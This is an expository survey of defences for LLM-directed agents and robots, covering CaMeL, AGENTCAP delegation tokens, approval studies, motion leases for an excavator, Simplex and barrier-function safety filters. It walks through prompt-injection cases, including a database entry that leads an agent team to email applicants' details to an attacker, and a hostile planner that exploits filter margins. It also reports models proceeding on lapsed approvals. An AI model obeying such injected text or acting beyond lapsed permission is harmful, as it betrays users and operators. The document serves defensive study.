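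A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. This model never reads emails, files or other outside data. When the program needs something from an email, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read the email and return a value. The program can use the value, but the privileged model never receives it, so an attacker's email can't add a step to the program.

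Untrusted text can still change a value the program uses. In Willison's example, the program finds Bob's address in an email and sends Bob a reminder. Whoever wrote the email could supply a different address, and the program would send the reminder there. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A policy for email might allow known recipients and ask the user about others.

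A delivery robot built this way would write its program before leaving the pharmacy, with Station 101 as a fixed destination. The program would treat the notice as data and never use it. But a robot has to respond to what it meets along the way, so the program would need a branch for each event the planner could foresee. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the two-model design cannot handle tasks in which untrusted data specifies the steps to take. Following the directions on a genuine diversion sign would be such a task.

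*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models, using teams of agents on the AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Most of that drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 36.1 and 24.6 percent. Claude Fable 5 started at 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 at zero, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might work on GPT-5.5. In a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

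Those tests used CaMeL without its tool-call policies, which reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 37.5 percent of tasks when nobody was attacking. With them off, it completed 67 to 71 percent and let a few attacks through. In one of those attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, so the file's author could again control what the agent did.

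Some of CaMeL's security also comes from failing to complete tasks. In tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 runs in which CaMeL resisted the attack without producing a usable result, and 4,706 of them contained at most two tool calls. That test used only MiniMax-M2.7, which often wrote incomplete programs, so a stronger model might do better.

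CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. A database entry contained a hostile instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its message to the third. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules, the third treated that message as an order from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

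The remedy gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, and blocked any instruction that depended on a tool's output. No attacks succeeded after that, but the completion rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. Robots that exchange messages in ordinary language would need a similar separation.

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they can't require the agent to finish something it has started. Similarly, a signed mission can forbid delivery to Station 103 but can't make the robot deliver to Station 101. Because CaMeL has a complete program before the agent does anything, Nikolaou and colleagues can address the limitation in CaMeL by checking the whole program with temporal logic, much as RoboGuard does. One of their rules requires that every open incident ticket eventually be closed.

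### Handing rights to another agent (AGENTCAP)

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a signed token for each tool call instead of one for a whole mission. In its banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The software tracks which values each source supplied and rejects the recipient unless it appears in a trusted source, such as the user's request. The software therefore doesn't have to work out which input influenced the model.

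An agent may pass some of its rights to another agent in the same session. The new token has to satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d,

where the primed letters describe the new token. The action a and the resource r stay the same. The number of permitted calls b and the expiry time e may shrink but not grow. The number of further handovers d has to fall each time, so every chain ends. A hospital's dispatch agent with permission to open a ward door three times in ten minutes could let a robot open it once in the next two. Before the door opens, a gateway checks every link back to the original token.

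The rule strictly limits expanding a right, but it also limits how far an agent can narrow one. Because the resource can't change, a dispatch agent whose token covers every door on a floor can't pass on access to just one door. The hospital would have to issue a separate token for each door from the start.

In controlled tests, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated rights or reuse them in another session. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 45.63 to 5.09 percent with GPT-4o and from 33.23 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. The completion rate for harmless tasks fell by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a planner takes.

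The 5.09 percent is more useful than AuthGuard-R's perfect score. AgentDojo defines a successful attack independently of AGENTCAP's policy, so the test could reveal attacks that the policy allowed. Some of the remaining attacks only needed the model to write a certain reply, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others used an argument that the policy's author had not protected or a data field that the author had not labeled. These omissions are the same kind of mistake as the missing battery condition.

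### Writing missions and approving changes

Somebody has to write a narrow mission for every errand. A hospital would probably use templates for routine deliveries, which saves time but repeats any omission in a template on every trip that uses it. The robot keeps stopping to request changes if the mission is too narrow, while a mission that is too broad permits a hostile planner more actions.

People tend to put these decisions off. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group wrote standing rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

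That group blocked a share of the excessive actions about 20 percentage points lower than people who approved every action individually. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 when asked. This suggests that asking a person is a weak safeguard when the person has no clear reason to refuse. The study doesn't show that signed missions would fail in the same way, because its categories were much broader than a mission.

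The wording of an approval question seems to affect how many unsafe requests people approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe ones. The rate fell to 32.5 percent when the screen also showed the exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log of events, and to 24.2 percent when it organized the same facts around the action's consequence. The difference between those two screens could be due to chance. With the consequence screen, the median decision took 33.2 seconds, about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

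At the pharmacy, the ordinary prompt is "Deliver to Station 103?" A better prompt would show the signed destination beside the new one and state that the change came from a piece of paper. Even with the better prompt, approving a quarter of unsafe changes would be far too many for a robot that carries medicine.

Willison warns that people who get frequent approval requests start saying yes to everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

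AuthGuard-R requires more people to approve riskier actions, so that they can save their attention for those actions. Ordinary travel along a public corridor needs only the operator's approval. Entering a restricted area might also need a supervisor's, and disabling a safety interlock might need approval from, say, three people in a group of five. Each approval names the exact mission version and action, so permission to enter one restricted room doesn't cover the next. The planner can't lower the requirement by describing the action differently, because the gate calculates the risk from the normalized action.

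*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found no production system that adapts approval to risk in this way, so there is little practical experience with it. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who has stolen fewer than the required number of keys can't fake a group approval. The proof doesn't cover the case where three honest people read the same misleading prompt and all press "approve".

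Requiring more people also makes the robot wait longer, and an approval may no longer fit the situation by the time the robot acts on it. Chepuri and Srivastava expect that waiting for supervisors may take longer than the cryptography. If a supervisor answers at 14:31, the original mission has expired, and the operator has to sign a new one before the nurse gets the medicine.

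## Permission withdrawn in mid-motion (an LLM-directed excavator)

AuthGuard-R checks an action before the robot starts it, but permission can be withdrawn before a long action finishes. Suppose an excavator has a full bucket and an approved order to dump the soil at a particular site. Swinging around, positioning the bucket and tipping it takes more than ten seconds. Halfway through the swing, the operator closes the site because someone has walked into it. The approval was correct when AuthGuard-R gave it, but without a further check the excavator will still dump the soil in the closed site.

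In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) designed a permission system for this situation and tested it on a simulated 30-ton excavator. The system also deals with cases where, before the machine moves, an attacker swaps the approved motion for another or the permission lapses while the machine waits to start.

### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call these time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) errors. A program checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds after something has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) cites a 1996 paper by Bishop and Dilger on file access for the definition.

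In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to one that only the administrator may change. The name is the same, so the program opens the wrong file. Programmers can prevent this by getting a fixed reference to the file before checking it, or by making the check and the use atomic, so that nothing can happen between them.

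Language models widen the gap because they can take seconds to decide. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents and found TOCTOU errors across them. For example, an advertisement might load over a button while the model is deciding to click it. Checking the page again just before the click shortened the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. Of the 66 everyday tasks in Lilienthal and Hong's test set, such as banking and handling email, 56 contained a possible gap.

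Approvals go out of date in the same way. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent went on to do. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script. In a separate test, when approvals lapsed without notice, all five language models mostly went ahead anyway, even if they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions for three of the models and fewer for the other two.

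Santos-Grueiro's remedy is a grant that covers one exact action, expires, and can be used only once. The service uses up the grant in the same atomic step that carries out the action. This works well for changing a database record, which happens at a single moment. An excavator's swing and dump take many seconds, so a check at the start is not enough.

### A lease on one motion

The excavator's planner proposes a skill, a destination, a target and a speed. Trusted software turns the proposal into a complete motion, which specifies the swing angle of the upper body and the angles of the boom, arm and bucket at every moment. A physical check tests whether the motion stays within the machine's mechanical limits. A gateway then compares the action with a signed mission contract and checks the provenance of its fields, much as AuthGuard-R does.

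If both checks pass, the gateway issues a lease, which is permission to carry out this motion once before a deadline. The lease contains hashes of the proposed action, the generated motion, the machine's measured state and the current mission contract. It also includes the operator's capability, the amount of drift allowed before the motion starts, and a nonce. The gateway protects all of this with a code that only its secret key can produce.

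Putting everything under one code stops an attacker from combining parts of different approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's support ticket example, one approval is live but applies to an old version of the ticket, while another applies to the current version but has been revoked. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version finds both, although no live approval covers the current version.

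The hash of the motion matters because a substituted motion may be acceptable by itself. In one test, the attacker used the approval for the dump site to present a motion that would dump on a different pad. The operator's contract allowed dumping on that pad too, so gates that only checked whether the motion was permitted let it through. The full design rejected it because the lease was for another motion.

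Just before the motion starts, the gateway locks its own records and the operator's revocation records. It then:

1. verifies that the lease is genuine, unexpired and unused;
2. compares the hashes with the action, the motion, the approved state and the current contract;
3. checks again that the operator's permission covers the action;
4. measures whether the joints are close enough to the start of the motion;
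5. marks the lease as used and sends the motion to the controller.

The locks prevent anyone from changing the permission during these steps. If the operator closes the site before the steps begin, the gateway refuses to start. If the operator closes it after the fifth step, a separate monitor has to detect the closure.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues assume an attacker who controls what the planner reads and proposes, and who can alter, delay or replay requests to start a motion. The trusted computing base includes the operator, the motion generator, the physical check, the sensors, the clock, the gateway and the controller. The guarantee also assumes that every actuator command passes through the gateway, so it does not cover an attacker who can write directly to the actuators.

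### Why an exact match fails

The strictest rule would be to refuse any motion if the machine's state had changed at all since approval. With sensitive enough sensors, this rule would block every motion, because a physical machine never stays in exactly the same state. Software services often use a similar rule, comparing a record's version number before they write to it.

In the simulated digging tests, the excavator held a full bucket for about a second between approval and start. Its joints moved during all 52 of these delays, by up to 0.0033 radians (about 0.2 degrees), so a check requiring an exact match would have refused every start.

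The design instead allows each joint to be up to ρ away from the start of the motion. To find ρ, the software samples 81 points in each phase of the motion. At each point, it calculates how much further the joints could move before one reached its limit or a hydraulic cylinder ran out of travel. It takes the smallest of these margins, m, and subtracts an allowance for movement between samples:

ρ = m − v̄Δτ/2.

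Here v̄ is the fastest planned joint speed and Δτ is the longest time between samples. If the result is negative, ρ is zero. For the motions tested, ρ was between 0.096 and 0.115 radians, or about 5.5 to 6.6 degrees.

That is around 30 times the largest drift at the start of a motion, and it may be too loose. The formula protects the joints and cylinders but does not include the distance to the edge of the approved site. The monitor also uses ρ as the limit on how far the arm may stray during the motion. With the bucket eight meters from the machine's center, 0.1 radians of swing would put it 80 centimeters to one side. The largest deviation in the tests was 0.070 radians, and none of the soil in the start-of-motion tests landed outside the approved site. A site with a worker just beyond its boundary would still need a second, tighter tolerance based on the distance to that boundary.

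### What each gate let through

Heydari Shahna and colleagues compared their design with simpler gates on 23 kinds of attack and five kinds of legitimate request. They generated 24 versions of each, making 552 attacks and 120 legitimate requests. A program separate from the gates judged whether each motion that started was authorized.

| Gate | Unauthorized motions started |
|---|---|
| No check | 504 |
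| Physical check only | 504 |
| Mission limits only | 240 |
| Mission limits and physical check | 240 |
| Full check at approval, but only the token's authenticity, expiry and single use at the start | 120 |
| Full check at the start, with an exact state match | 0 |
| Full design, with a tolerance for drift | 0 |

Even the gate with no checks scored 504 rather than 552, because 48 cases could not count against any gate. Half of these tested the physical check by requesting a dangerous target that the operator had authorized, so starting the motion would have been unsafe but not unauthorized. The other half tried to write directly to the actuators, which always failed because the simulated actuators accepted commands from only one source. The full design's result is therefore better understood as zero out of 504.

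The physical check stopped no unauthorized motions, either alone or combined with mission limits. The gate that did its full check only at approval failed 120 times. These failures came from attacks on the gap between approval and the start of motion, in which the attacker substituted a contract or target, the permission was no longer valid, or the machine's state had changed.

The full design allowed all 120 legitimate requests. The version that required an exact match refused 24 of them, in which the tip of the tool had moved 4 millimeters, within the 10 millimeters allowed in this test.

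These results are more informative than AuthGuard-R's 109 rejections out of 109, because the same attacks defeated simpler gates and a separate program did the scoring. Removing the freshness check also let 72 attacks succeed, and removing provenance, revocation or the link between the lease and the motion let 48 succeed in each case. But the team wrote both the attacks and the defense, so the test covers only weaknesses they had thought of. An automated attacker that could read the gate's reasons for refusing failed in all 5,120 attempts on the full design, but it worked by altering the team's own attack templates.

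We can learn much less from the tests with real language models. The team used two small Qwen2.5 planners, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. With no gate, 29 or 30 of every 30 attacked prompts led to an unauthorized command. Mission limits combined with the physical check blocked all of them, as did the full design, so these tests give no reason to prefer the lease. The planners were also far weaker than current models, though that matters less for a gateway than for a prompt filter.

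The benefit of checking again when a motion starts was clearer in the digging simulations, which used scripted proposals instead of a language model. The excavator carried between 1,032 and 1,719 kilograms of soil. The operator closed the site half a second after approval, about half a second before the motion was due to start. With the gate that did its full check only at approval, the excavator dumped the whole load into the closed site. The same happened with the physical check, both with and without mission limits. With the full design, the excavator kept the soil in its bucket and dumped it under a new lease after the site reopened.

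### Stopping with a full bucket

During the motion, the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds that the permission is still valid, the contract is unchanged, and the joints are within ρ of their planned positions. If any check fails, it closes the record of the motion and requests a stop.

The simplest way to stop is to freeze the arm, by telling every joint to hold its planned position at that instant. But the upper body of a 30-ton machine is still turning, with more than a ton of soil at the end of its arm. Heydari Shahna and colleagues instead compute a new motion that brings the machine to rest. Each joint follows a quintic, or fifth-degree, polynomial in time:

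u(τ) = c₀ + c₁τ + c₂τ² + c₃τ³ + c₄τ⁴ + c₅τ⁵.

Six conditions determine the six coefficients. The stop begins with the position, speed and acceleration at the moment of interruption, and it ends at a chosen position with zero speed and acceleration. The controller therefore never receives a sudden jump in any of the three. If the bucket would end up tipped too far to hold its load, the software changes the endpoint so that the bucket curls back to its carrying angle.

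The software tries stopping times from 0.5 to 8 seconds, in steps of 0.05 seconds. It uses the first one that passes checks on joint limits, cylinder travel, hydraulic flow and acceleration at 41 points.

To test this, the team closed the site at ten different times in each of four digging cases. Dumping began 11.3 seconds after the start. The table gives the worst result for each method. The last three columns cover closures during the swing.

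| Response to closure | Soil in closed site, closed before dumping | Soil in closed site, closed during dumping | Time to settle | Swing back | Peak swing torque, share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freeze the arm | 0 | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 24.9° | 102% |
| Computed stop, no curl | – | 0.51 m³ | – | – | – |
| Computed stop with curl | 0 | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 0.05° | 74% |

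Freezing the arm and the computed stop both kept all the soil out if the site closed before dumping began. Once the bucket was tipping, some soil was already falling and could not be stopped. Freezing the arm then released at most another 0.02 cubic meters, compared with 0.12 for the computed stop with the curl and 0.29 without it.

Freezing did better on the measure the revocation was meant to protect, but it strained the machine much more. When the site closed during the swing, freezing kept the swing drive at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds. The upper body overshot and then swung back by nearly 25 degrees. A designer might get better results by freezing the arm during dumping and using the computed stop during the swing, but the team didn't test that combination.

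The computed stop is smoother, but the machine can still swing as much as 33 degrees further before it comes to rest. With the bucket eight meters out, that is about four and a half meters of travel after the operator has withdrawn permission. The checks on the stop cover the machine's own limits but not people or objects in its path. If the operator closed the site because of a person, that person's location matters more than the drive torque.

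Revoking permission for a loaded swing, unlike revoking access to a file, requires another movement to stop the machine. Stopping takes time, strains the machine and may drop part of the load. Somebody has to decide in advance which of these effects is acceptable, and the system needs enough authority to carry out the stop after the original permission is gone.

European product law already accounts for the harm that stopping a machine can cause. The EU's Machinery Regulation, in the consolidated text published by EUR-Lex (2026), requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger or allow protective movements. The regulation also requires designers to prevent a machine from dropping pieces it is holding, and it allows the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine to move it to a safe position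 as well as stop it. Similarly, if a hospital pharmacy cancels an errand while a delivery robot is passing through a fire door, the robot should clear the doorway before it stops.

Under the regulation, releasing an emergency stop may allow a restart but must not cause one. The excavator follows a similar rule. Reopening the site doesn't restore the old lease, so the software has to generate a new motion from rest and get a new lease for it. The excavator recovered this way in all 96 runs that the monitor interrupted.

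### The delay before a stop

Heydari Shahna and colleagues paused the simulated excavator while the software computed each stop. The computation took a median of 142 milliseconds, or about 14 of the monitor's checking intervals. A real excavator would keep moving during that time, and soil would keep falling if the bucket was tipping.

The delay also creates a new TOCTOU error inside the defense. The stop is computed from the machine's planned state at the moment the monitor detected the closure. By the time the stop is ready, a real machine would have moved and might have changed speed. A designer could predict where the machine will be when the computation finishes, or always keep a recently computed stop ready. Either method would need testing on a moving machine, because the reported torque and soil figures are based on the assumption that the computation takes no time.

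The team's formal guarantee allows for the delay but doesn't limit it. The monitor detects a recorded revocation within 10 milliseconds, and the stop begins within a further time δ, provided the software finishes in that time and finds a stop that passes its checks. The software found one in every test. If it failed to find one, the excavator would need a simpler fallback controller.

All the evidence about the excavator comes from simulation. The team repeated the movements without a load in a second physics program and got almost identical paths, which is good evidence that the arm's geometry is right. This test doesn't support the soil figures, which depend on a single model of how soil cuts, spills and falls.

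*NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a physical robot, a Unitree Go2 robot dog that was given a numbered permission to move. Every command carries the number of the permission under which the software issued it. Revoking the permission raises the current number, so a filter on the robot should reject any late command from the planner.

Two systems were compared in 30 trials each. The first handled an obstacle warning at the next regular control step. The second revoked permission immediately and also let the planner run while the robot was moving. In 95 percent of cases, the robot stopped within 1,840 milliseconds with the first system and within 180 milliseconds with the second. With immediate revocation but no planning during motion, the corresponding figure was 420 milliseconds. The first system missed seven stops and the second missed none.

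Commands issued under a revoked permission got through in eight trials with the first system and one with the second. The number check should have prevented the second system's failure, so the robot's software evidently did not work as designed. LiDAR readings triggered these revocations, and nobody was attacking the robot. The trials are therefore good evidence about how quickly a small robot can stop, but weak evidence about whether an attacker could prevent that.

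Zhou and colleagues counted the robot as stopped only when a separate measurement showed its speed staying below a threshold. This is a sensible precaution, because revoking a permission doesn't prove that anything has stopped. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a controller that cancels a software task, revokes its token and detects that its process has exited, while another service can still act on a message it already accepted from the task. In their design, every service that could act must install its own barrier against the old permission, and the controller treats missing evidence as "indeterminate", not as success. Even then, their guarantee doesn't cover whether physical movement has ended.

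The excavator's monitor can act on a site closure only if the closure appears in the records it checks. If the operator closes the site by radio and an attacker jams the signal, the excavator will carry on until its permission expires. Very short permissions that the operator's equipment keeps renewing would limit that time. The EU regulation similarly requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set period. But with such short permissions, anyone who can jam the radio can stop the excavator, even while it is swinging a load.

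## Physical limits below the planner (the Simplex architecture)

The excavator's monitor can withdraw a permission, but it still needs a controller that can bring the machine safely to rest. Simplex, an older design from flight and industrial control, is built around such a controller. It lets an untrusted controller run the machine only while a simple, verified one could still take over and keep it safe.

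### Letting the simple part decide

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast sorting program may be too complex to verify, so the system also keeps a slow one that is easy to verify. The fast program runs first, but it can access the list only through a small verified component that can rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. This component also checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever replaces the fast program, including a human.

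Because it is often impossible to tell whether a command to a machine is "correct" in this sense, Simplex checks the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it and the simple controller takes over. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has its own sophisticated control software and a second controller based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the first controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the second can handle.

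Engineers call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted controller was a student pilot. The student passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

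The monitor has to act before the robot breaks a rule. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

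### Control barrier functions

A basic Simplex monitor does nothing until the last safe moment and then hands over control completely. A control barrier function gives a smoother version that can adjust each command slightly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the machine by

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, and ẋ is its rate of change. The command is u. The function f describes how the state changes with no command, and g describes the effect of the command. The designer then chooses a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe, so the safe set is

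C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

A command is acceptable if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is how fast h would change under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. Near the edge h may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The filter sends the motors the acceptable command closest to the one the planner asked for.

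Suppose the hospital robot moves at v = 1.5 meters per second, takes τ = 0.1 seconds to react, and can brake at a = 2 meters per second squared. It travels 0.15 meters before the brakes act and 0.5625 meters while braking:

vτ + v²/(2a) = 0.15 + 0.5625 ≈ 0.71 meters.

If d is the distance to a stationary obstacle, a natural choice for h is the distance left over after stopping:

h = d − vτ − v²/(2a).

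Let u be the robot's acceleration, with negative values for braking, and let α(h) = 2h. The distance d shrinks at speed v, and working out ḣ turns the condition into an upper limit on acceleration:

u ≤ (2h − v) / (τ + v/a).

| Distance | Speed | Planner's request | Highest acceptable u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.5 m/s | Hold speed | +1.26 m/s² | Passed unchanged |
| 1.00 m | 1.5 m/s | Hold speed | −1.09 m/s² | Altered to moderate braking |
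| 0 m | 0 m/s | Drive forward | 0 m/s² | Refused, and the robot stays put |
| 0.60 m | 1.5 m/s | Hold speed | −2.03 m/s² | No acceptable command exists |

(A designer would measure the distance to a margin in front of the obstacle, so that "0 m" doesn't mean touching it.)

In the last row, a person steps out 0.6 meters ahead, and the condition requires harder braking than the robot can manage. Even at full braking, the robot reaches the person at about 0.67 meters per second. The mathematics guarantees that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there, but this robot was outside the set as soon as the person appeared.

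When several limits conflict, a filter can also be left with no acceptable command. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that a designer can run in advance to find where this happens. The tests apply only to machines that a linear model describes well.

### When the sensor or the model is wrong

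Suppose the range sensor reads half a meter too long, and a basic Simplex monitor brakes only when the reading falls to 0.71 meters, the shortest distance its rule allows. The obstacle is then 0.21 meters away, and the robot hits it at about 1.4 meters per second, almost full speed. If the sensor reads half a meter too short, the robot just stops early, but an attacker who can fake short readings can keep it from ever delivering the medicine.

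A designer can allow for ordinary sensor error by subtracting the largest expected error from each reading. That doesn't work against someone who sends false range data, as in RIPA, because the attacker chooses the size of the error.

With several sensors, the filter can allow only commands that are safe in every state that is plausible given the readings, as *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) proposes. If one range sensor shows 0.6 meters and another shows 1.1, the filter would assume the obstacle is 0.6 meters away. An attacker would then have to corrupt both sensors to cause a collision, but could stop the robot by corrupting only one. In tests reported in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a filter kept a drone out of unsafe regions while one of the drone's two sensor units was under attack.

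The physical model matters as much as the readings. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine differs from it significantly. Fairly ordinary changes can double the distance the robot needs:

| Situation at 1.5 m/s | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As modeled | 0.71 m |
| Robot was accelerating at 2 m/s² during the reaction time | 0.88 m |
| Wet floor halves the braking | 1.28 m |
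| Person walks toward the robot at 1 m/s | 1.56 m |

### Against a hostile planner

The proof doesn't depend on where commands come from. Hobbs and colleagues say that an assured mechanism keeps the system safe regardless of the primary controller, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the planner completely. No jailbreak or printed notice can change the robot's stopping distance. Another big practical advantage is that the operator can install a new language model without verifying the filter again.

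However, a hostile planner makes small errors in the filter's model more dangerous. A normal planner rarely drives the robot at the limit of what the filter allows, so a braking estimate that is 10 percent too optimistic might go unnoticed for years. A hostile one can keep the robot at that limit until it reaches a wet floor, where it may not stop in time. It can also steer the robot toward things the sensors tend to miss, such as a glass door or a staircase going down. Tests with a normal planner will produce few of these situations.

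Some versions return control to the planner as soon as the machine is back in the safe set, while others keep the simple controller in charge until a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues call the second kind "latched". Latching helps against a hostile planner, which could otherwise steer straight back toward the obstacle. However, someone who triggers the latch repeatedly can keep the robot out of service.

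The guarantee covers only hazards that the designer wrote into h. In the example, h contains a distance and a speed, but no term for a sharp object in the gripper or for the package on board. The robot can also reach Station 103 without h falling below zero. Similarly, the physical check alone stopped none of the unauthorized motions in the excavator tests.

### Two gates with different jobs

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that a robot needs both a decision gate and an action gate. The decision gate checks the meaning and context of whole plans, and can reject a plan or request clarification from the user. The action gate limits the commands sent to the motors, regardless of how the plan was produced. Both are needed because the action gate can't detect that handing someone a knife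 might be dangerous, while the decision gate is too slow to prevent a collision and may itself depend on a language model that an attacker can fool. RoboGuard's temporal-logic rules would belong in the decision gate, and a barrier function in the action gate.

Kim and colleagues also propose that the two gates share information. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. The monitoring software raises the action gate's minimum distance from the child from the usual 0.3 meters to 1.0 meter, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there with the pan.

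This is a position paper with no experiments. The link between the gates creates a risk if a language model sets the clearance, because hostile text might cause the model to set it too small. A designer could let the model increase the clearance but never reduce it below a fixed minimum. An attacker could then make the robot stay too far away to be useful, but could not bring it closer to the child than that minimum.

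An action gate resembles Anderson's reference monitor, since both stand between an untrusted component and something worth protecting. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, separate the two ideas. The first concerns how a system enforces a policy, while runtime assurance concerns the relationship between an untrusted controller, a monitor and a trusted fallback. On the hospital robot, the difference looks like this:

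| | Reference monitor | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Does the policy permit this request? | Can the machine still recover afterward? |
| Response to a bad request | Refuse it | Replace it with a safe command |
| Depends on | A correct policy | A correct physical model, live sensor data and a working fallback |
| Clear route to Station 103 | Refuses | Allows |

A file server can refuse a request and do nothing, but a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second keeps moving until something stops it. The design therefore needs runtime assurance to stop the robot, in addition to the reference monitor's concept of who is entitled to what.

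Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, propose a common format for the step between them. Software checks one complete action against the policy and the evidence, and may then issue an "execution grant" that works once, for that action only. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. The tests used simulated financial transfers and no robot. Wu and colleagues also say that their format doesn't ensure that every path to the protected system requires a grant.

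### Tests with vision-language-action models

Three research groups have recently put barrier filters under π0.5, a vision-language-action model for robot arms. This setup has no readable plan for a decision gate to check, so the filter has to stop more of the unsafe actions.

- Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding, using a map of occupied space that the software rebuilds from depth sensors as the arm moves.
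- Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and track one hazard with a camera.
- Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, protect only the end of the arm, but treat every tracked object as an obstacle except the one the robot is meant to handle.

All three used simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles added.

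| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without → with filter | Tasks done with no collision, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Stationary | 76.9% → 8.8% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 21.4% → 55.8% |

The groups scored collisions differently, so the rows don't show which filter is best. But in each row, the filter prevented well over half of the collisions and at least nearly doubled the share of tasks that went entirely well.

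Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested the filter on a small physical arm. They recorded contact with the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11 with the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues ran a larger physical arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and it finished two tasks in a row without leaving the safe set. Their model proposed movements 10 times a second, and the filter corrected them 150 times a second.

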